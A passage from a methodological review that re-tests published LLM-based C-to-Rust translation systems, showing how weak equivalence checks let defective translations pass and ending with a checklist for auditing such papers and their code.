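In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) translate eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Their checker represents the inputs to the compiled C and Rust programs as symbols, then uses a solver to search for values that make the two programs behave differently. If none exist, it declares the programs equivalent, as it did for 109 of 115 programs. To test the checker, they altered one field of a compiled program at a time and confirmed with a separate interpreter that the behaviour had changed. The checker caught all 119 of these changes. It also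 correctly accepted programs compared with themselves in all 359 tests.

By the rule of three, a perfect score on 119 alterations still allows a miss rate of up to about 2.5% for bugs of that kind. A model's mistakes may also be subtler than a change to one field. But the test rules out a checker that accepts everything, which the success rate alone can't do.

The share of wrong translations that a check catches has a large effect on what a success rate means. Suppose every correct translation passes, and call the published success rate *s* and the share of wrong translations caught *d*. Then

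share of all translations that are wrong = (1 − *s*) / *d*

If the published success rate is 90%, then 10% of the translations failed the check. If the check catches half of the wrong translations, 20% of all the translations are wrong. If it catches a fifth, half are wrong. Planted bugs give only a rough estimate of *d*, the share of wrong translations that the check catches. The estimate is probably too high, because a repair loop has already removed many of the mistakes that its check finds easily.

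Dasu and colleagues' experiments also show how much a score can depend on the check used. They asked Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced, to translate 51 eBPF programs and keep working until it believed each translation was equivalent. All 51 translations compiled (100%) and 49 passed the kernel's own safety check (96%), but the equivalence checker accepted only 11 (22%). The 22% may be too low, since the checker also rejects some translations for keeping data in a different kind of storage and counts programs too complex to analyse as failures.

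### How the re-test worked

Eleven of the 34 systems came with both the original C and their own Rust in a form that ordinary users can run. Heimdall dropped out because its programs run inside the kernel, and Hassnain couldn't build the C supplied with another system, Rustine. For each of the eleven, he followed the same steps:

1. Build the original C and the released Rust.
2. Generate inputs with fixed scripts, without a language model.
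3. Run both programs on each input and compare every output.
4. Discard differences on inputs where the C has undefined behaviour.
5. Read the Rust to find the cause of each remaining difference, and count each cause as one defect.
6. Plant bugs in translations that agree with the C, and see how many the re-test catches.

The scripts test functions and command-line programs differently. A function that takes integers is tested with the smallest and largest allowed values, powers of two, the numbers on either side of those powers, and some values in between. A command-line program is run with each option alone and with pairs of options, for up to 3,000 cases per utility. Its inputs include empty, binary and very large files, a missing file, and a directory in place of a file. Someone auditing another system could reuse this list almost unchanged.

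Hassnain compared outputs no more strictly than the system's own check had. He also didn't count a translation as defective if its output differed only in error messages. Of 180 candidate defects, 160 remained after all the exclusions.

The share of planted bugs that the re-test caught ranged from 20% for C2SaferRust to 91% for PtrTrans. A re-test that finds no defects is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct translation for some systems than for others.

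### What the re-test found

Every one of the eleven systems had released at least one defective translation. The table adds up Hassnain's counts for each.

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by the system's check | Planted bugs the re-test caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | at least 78% (numbers), 60% (arrays) |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
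| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | – |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | 0 | 91% |

About one in eight of the tested translations had a defect. FLOURINE's check rejected all six of its defective translations. The other three systems with a zero in the fourth column left no verdict on their defective translations, so their zeros don't show that their checks worked.

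Of the 160 defects, 93 caused wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs, such as text where the program expects a number. In 12, the Rust code matched a bug fix or a stored answer instead of the C code. The last defect involved shifting a negative number.

Of the 86 defective translations that the systems' own checks had accepted, 56 failed on ordinary inputs. VERT produced 48 of the 86, so at least eight of the 56 came from other systems. In 81 of the 86 cases, the translation passed because the released check never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the defect.

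### How wrong translations passed

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) aims to combine readable Rust with a formal guarantee. The system compiles the source program to WebAssembly, a low-level format, and converts that mechanically into Rust. The result is almost unreadable but should behave like the original, so it serves as the oracle for checking a second version written by a language model. VERT compares the two on random inputs with a tool called bolero. If they agree, it runs Kani, a model checker, which can cover a whole range of inputs at once by treating the input as a symbol. With Claude 2, which is long superseded, 54% of translations passed the random tests and 42% passed a Kani check that follows loops for a limited number of steps.

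A Kani check ends with an assertion that the two results are equal, and it succeeds if Kani can't make the assertion fail. It therefore also succeeds if the program can never reach the assertion. Hassnain found that the released check ran the model's function on the fixed number 12 and then restricted the oracle's input to 0 or 1. None of the 90 recorded passes for this check had reached the assertion.

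One of the functions calculates hexagonal numbers:

| *n* | C: *n*(2*n* − 1) | Rust: *n*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |

The Rust code is wrong for every *n* above 1, yet it passed both checks. To catch the error, the check needed a reachable assertion and also a wider range of inputs, because the two formulas agree on 0 and 1.

The released command for the random tests only replays saved inputs, and only two of the 506 benchmarks included any. Yang and colleagues may have generated new inputs, but their records don't show which mode they used. Hassnain generated new inputs for the 36 defective functions that take single numbers, for 30 seconds each. The tool reported failures in 24 of them, but the failure was a real difference on a valid input in only six.

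Readers could have spotted a warning sign in the paper by Yang and colleagues, where the example check generates a random input but never passes it to the model's function. This may be a mistake in preparing the figure, but it is a good reason to read the code.

**SACTOR read only the exit code.** *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces one C function at a time with Rust and runs the whole program's tests. The model gets up to six attempts and is shown the failures, and the same tests determine the success rate. The best results were 93% and 84% on two sets of 100 small programs. The later conference paper, *SACTOR* (2026), adds a harder sample of 50 projects from CRUST-Bench, with average success rates of 85% for C-like Rust and 52% for idiomatic Rust.

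Hassnain tested 34 other translations, because the ones behind the headline figures weren't released. In the translation of Holdem-Odds, a poker program, a placeholder function returned "true" for every card. SACTOR's test detected the error and printed a failure message, but exited with code 0, which signals success. The check used only the exit code, so it accepted the translation. The other four defective translations passed because SACTOR's tests didn't include the inputs that break them.

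Two more systems compared only part of the result. One of C2SaferRust's tests sends the output of `head` to a special Linux file that rejects all data, and checks only the error message and exit code. The translation had lost 4,095 bytes of the input, but the test didn't check the text. RustMap, which translated the compression program bzip2, ran the translation's compressed files through a recovery tool before checking them. The tool removed 5,000 stray zero bytes from the start of every file. Ordinary bzip2 can't open the files with those bytes in place.

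**His2Trans replaced the tests.** *His2Trans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100% pass rate on 52 tests across eight open-source C projects. One project, a small library called buffer, has 23 functions and 14 tests.

Hassnain found that those 14 tests were not the project's own and that none of them called `buffer_append_n`, which should add the first *n* characters of a string to a buffer. When *n* is 1 and the string is "hello", the C version adds "h", but the Rust version adds the whole word. The project's own test for this function fails on the Rust version.

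His2Trans's repair loop runs no tests, so it couldn't have fitted its code to these 14. So even a score from tests that the loop never used can fail to reveal a broken function. A much larger test run can miss a failure too. Syzygy tested its translation of the compression program Zopfli on a million random inputs of at least ten characters, but the translation fails on an empty input.

**C2SaferRust's log didn't match its release.** As described earlier, the released `tail` prints the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes. This happens because the rewritten code stores the `-c` option in a new local variable, but the rest of the program still reads the old global one, which hasn't changed.

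C2SaferRust's log records that rewrite as passing. When Hassnain ran the same tests on the released code, two of the 27 failed, one of them because of `tail`. It isn't clear why the log doesn't match these results, but rerunning the tests before publication would have revealed the discrepancy.

FLOURINE's check, by contrast, worked, but its release contained the wrong files for some translations. Of the 286 translations labelled successful that Hassnain tested, FLOURINE's own log lists 20 as rejected. In each case, the release contained the first attempt instead of the one the fuzzer later accepted. Six of the 20 were defective, including the sound-card function described earlier.

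**ACTOR's hidden tests left out unusual input.** Schesch and Ernst's evaluation avoids most of these problems. The agent couldn't see the tests, and Okhravi and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the independent evaluator for DARPA's TRACTOR programme, created the benchmark. The comparison also worked, because when Hassnain replayed 1,129 of the recorded test inputs, they exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already counted as failures.

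But his own inputs exposed the 26 defective translations, mentioned earlier, that ACTOR had counted as correct. ACTOR had accepted at most 139 of the 149 translations he tested, so at least 18.7% of the accepted ones were defective. Of the 26, 14 differed only in how they parsed numbers, nine crashed on missing input or on text that isn't valid UTF-8, and the other three involved a very long line, the spelling of "not a number", and a shifted negative value.

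The affected translations, a fifth of the total, can still be usable. A program that reads only files written by another program may never receive " 12" where it expects "12". The number-parsing defects may also be easy to fix, because one well-tested helper function that follows C's rules could be reused in many programs. But a team whose users type their own input should expect more failures than the published success rate of 94–96% suggests.

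AdaTrans did better at keeping defective translations out of its score, counting only one of its nine defective translations as solved. That program crashes when the input is 1, which the larger test suite did not include.

### How much the re-test can tell us

The number of defects found depends on the inputs tried. For C2SaferRust, the re-test missed most of the planted bugs, mainly because its inputs never ran the code that contained them, so those four utilities may have many more defects than the nine it found. Comparing the systems' defect counts would therefore be a mistake. The systems also translate different kinds of code, and a textbook sorting function gives a translator far fewer chances to go wrong than `tail` does.

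The counts also don't measure harm. A defect that affects every user counts the same as one that needs a malformed file. The split between ordinary and unusual inputs helps, but a language-model assistant assigned those classes, and a person checked only a small sample without seeing the assistant's labels. Hassnain also added three of the exclusion rules after seeing the cases they would remove, but those rules excluded only three candidates, so they can't have changed the overall result much.

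The largest gap is that he could test only eleven of the systems. The other 23 remain unchecked and could be better or worse. Releasing code makes errors easier to find, and it would be unfair to trust authors less for doing so. Even for the eleven, the sample was sometimes tiny. PtrTrans had released its Rust for one of 16 projects, and only two of RustAssure's 151 archived functions could run on their own.

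The findings also apply to the released files, which may differ from those used in the original experiments. This matters a good deal for VERT and FLOURINE. A mismatch means that nobody outside the project can confirm the published figure, but it doesn't prove that the figure was wrong.

### Checking earlier verdicts with an agent

Hassnain looked for inputs on which two programs differ, while *MatchFixAgent* uses language models to judge whether two programs are equivalent. Six separate analyses compare a source function with its translation, for instance in how they handle errors or which library functions they call. A coding agent then writes and runs tests based on these analyses, and another agent gives the verdict. The evaluation used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now long superseded. Each pair cost $1.22 and took about five minutes.

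The researchers applied it to 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects in six language combinations. Earlier tools had evaluated most of these pairs by running tests. The 27.2% disagreement rate amounts to 428 pairs. Two people reviewed a sample of these, and 145 cases remained after exclusions.

| Source of the earlier verdicts | Languages | Verdicts that disagreed | MatchFixAgent right, among reviewed disagreements |
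|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | Go to Rust | 36.3% | 84.1% |
| AlphaTrans | Java to Python | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Skel | Python to JavaScript | 20.7% | 53.5% |
| RustRepoTrans | C, Java and Python to Rust | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| All | | 27.2% | 60.7% |

If the reviewed cases are typical, about one in six of the earlier verdicts and one in ten of MatchFixAgent's were wrong. Both figures leave out cases where the two verdicts agreed but were wrong. Such cases seem to be rare, since the reviewers checked 110 translations on which the verdicts agreed and upheld the verdict on 106.

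Weak tests caused 42 of the 88 wrong verdicts from the earlier tools. In one example, a Go function that counts the characters in a string became a Rust function that counts bytes. The existing tests used only plain English letters, which take one byte each, so the results matched. MatchFixAgent revealed the difference by testing an emoji, which takes four bytes. In another 27 cases, the earlier tool had converted test data between the languages incorrectly, and may have rejected some correct translations as a result.

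MatchFixAgent's own errors were mostly of a different kind. The reviewers traced 30 of its 57 wrong verdicts to hallucination, in which the model described behaviour the code didn't have. In seven others, it found a real difference, but on an input that could never occur in the finished program. It did poorly on RustRepoTrans partly because people had deliberately restructured some of the benchmark's functions to suit Rust, which made exact equivalence the wrong standard for them.

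An agent like this is useful for finding suspicious translations in a large release, especially with a newer model. Its verdict shouldn't replace the published one until someone has run both programs on the input it proposes and seen that their outputs differ.

### A checklist for a paper and its code

The first three steps need only the paper. The others need the released code, and they start with the quickest.

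1. **Write down what counts as a success.** Note whether the unit is a test, a function or a program, how many the authors started with, and what they left out, such as translations that didn't compile.

2. **Find out which tests the repair loop could run.** If the same tests decide the score, treat it as a pass rate on given tests. If the authors describe the final tests as hidden, look for evidence that nobody used them to tune prompts or choose between versions.

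3. **Look for a test of the check.** The useful figure is the share of known-wrong translations that it rejects. Without one, the success rate could come from a check that accepts almost anything.

4. **Match the release to the results.** Count the translations and compare the total with the paper. Then look up a sample of them in the logs to confirm that the check accepted those exact files. This would have exposed FLOURINE's 20 rejected files.

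5. **Run the released check on the released translations.** Use the authors' command and compiler version, and note how many tests or inputs actually run. A test tool can report success after running none, as VERT's could.

6. **Break a translation on purpose.** Make one function return a fixed wrong value and run the check again. If it still passes, find out whether the tests call that function and whether the check reads their results. For a model checker, replace the final comparison with `assert!(false)`, which fails whenever the program reaches it. If the tool still reports success, the comparison never ran.

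7. **List what the tests leave out.** A coverage report on the C program shows which functions and options they never reach. Compare the tests with the original project's suite too, because the authors may have replaced it.

8. **Try some inputs of your own.** Good ones to start with are an empty input, a number with a space before it or letters after it, the largest and smallest integers, a very long line, a zero byte and text that isn't valid UTF-8. Compare everything the two programs print, return and write to disk.

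9. **Confirm each difference before counting it.** Rule out undefined behaviour and inputs that the documentation forbids, then group the remaining differences by their cause in the Rust.

10. **Choose the sample at random and report its size.** If one accepted translation in ten is defective, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. The audit still has to recognise it, so plant some bugs and report how many your inputs catch. "We found defects in 3 of 30 accepted translations, with inputs that caught 60% of planted bugs" is a result that another reader can use.
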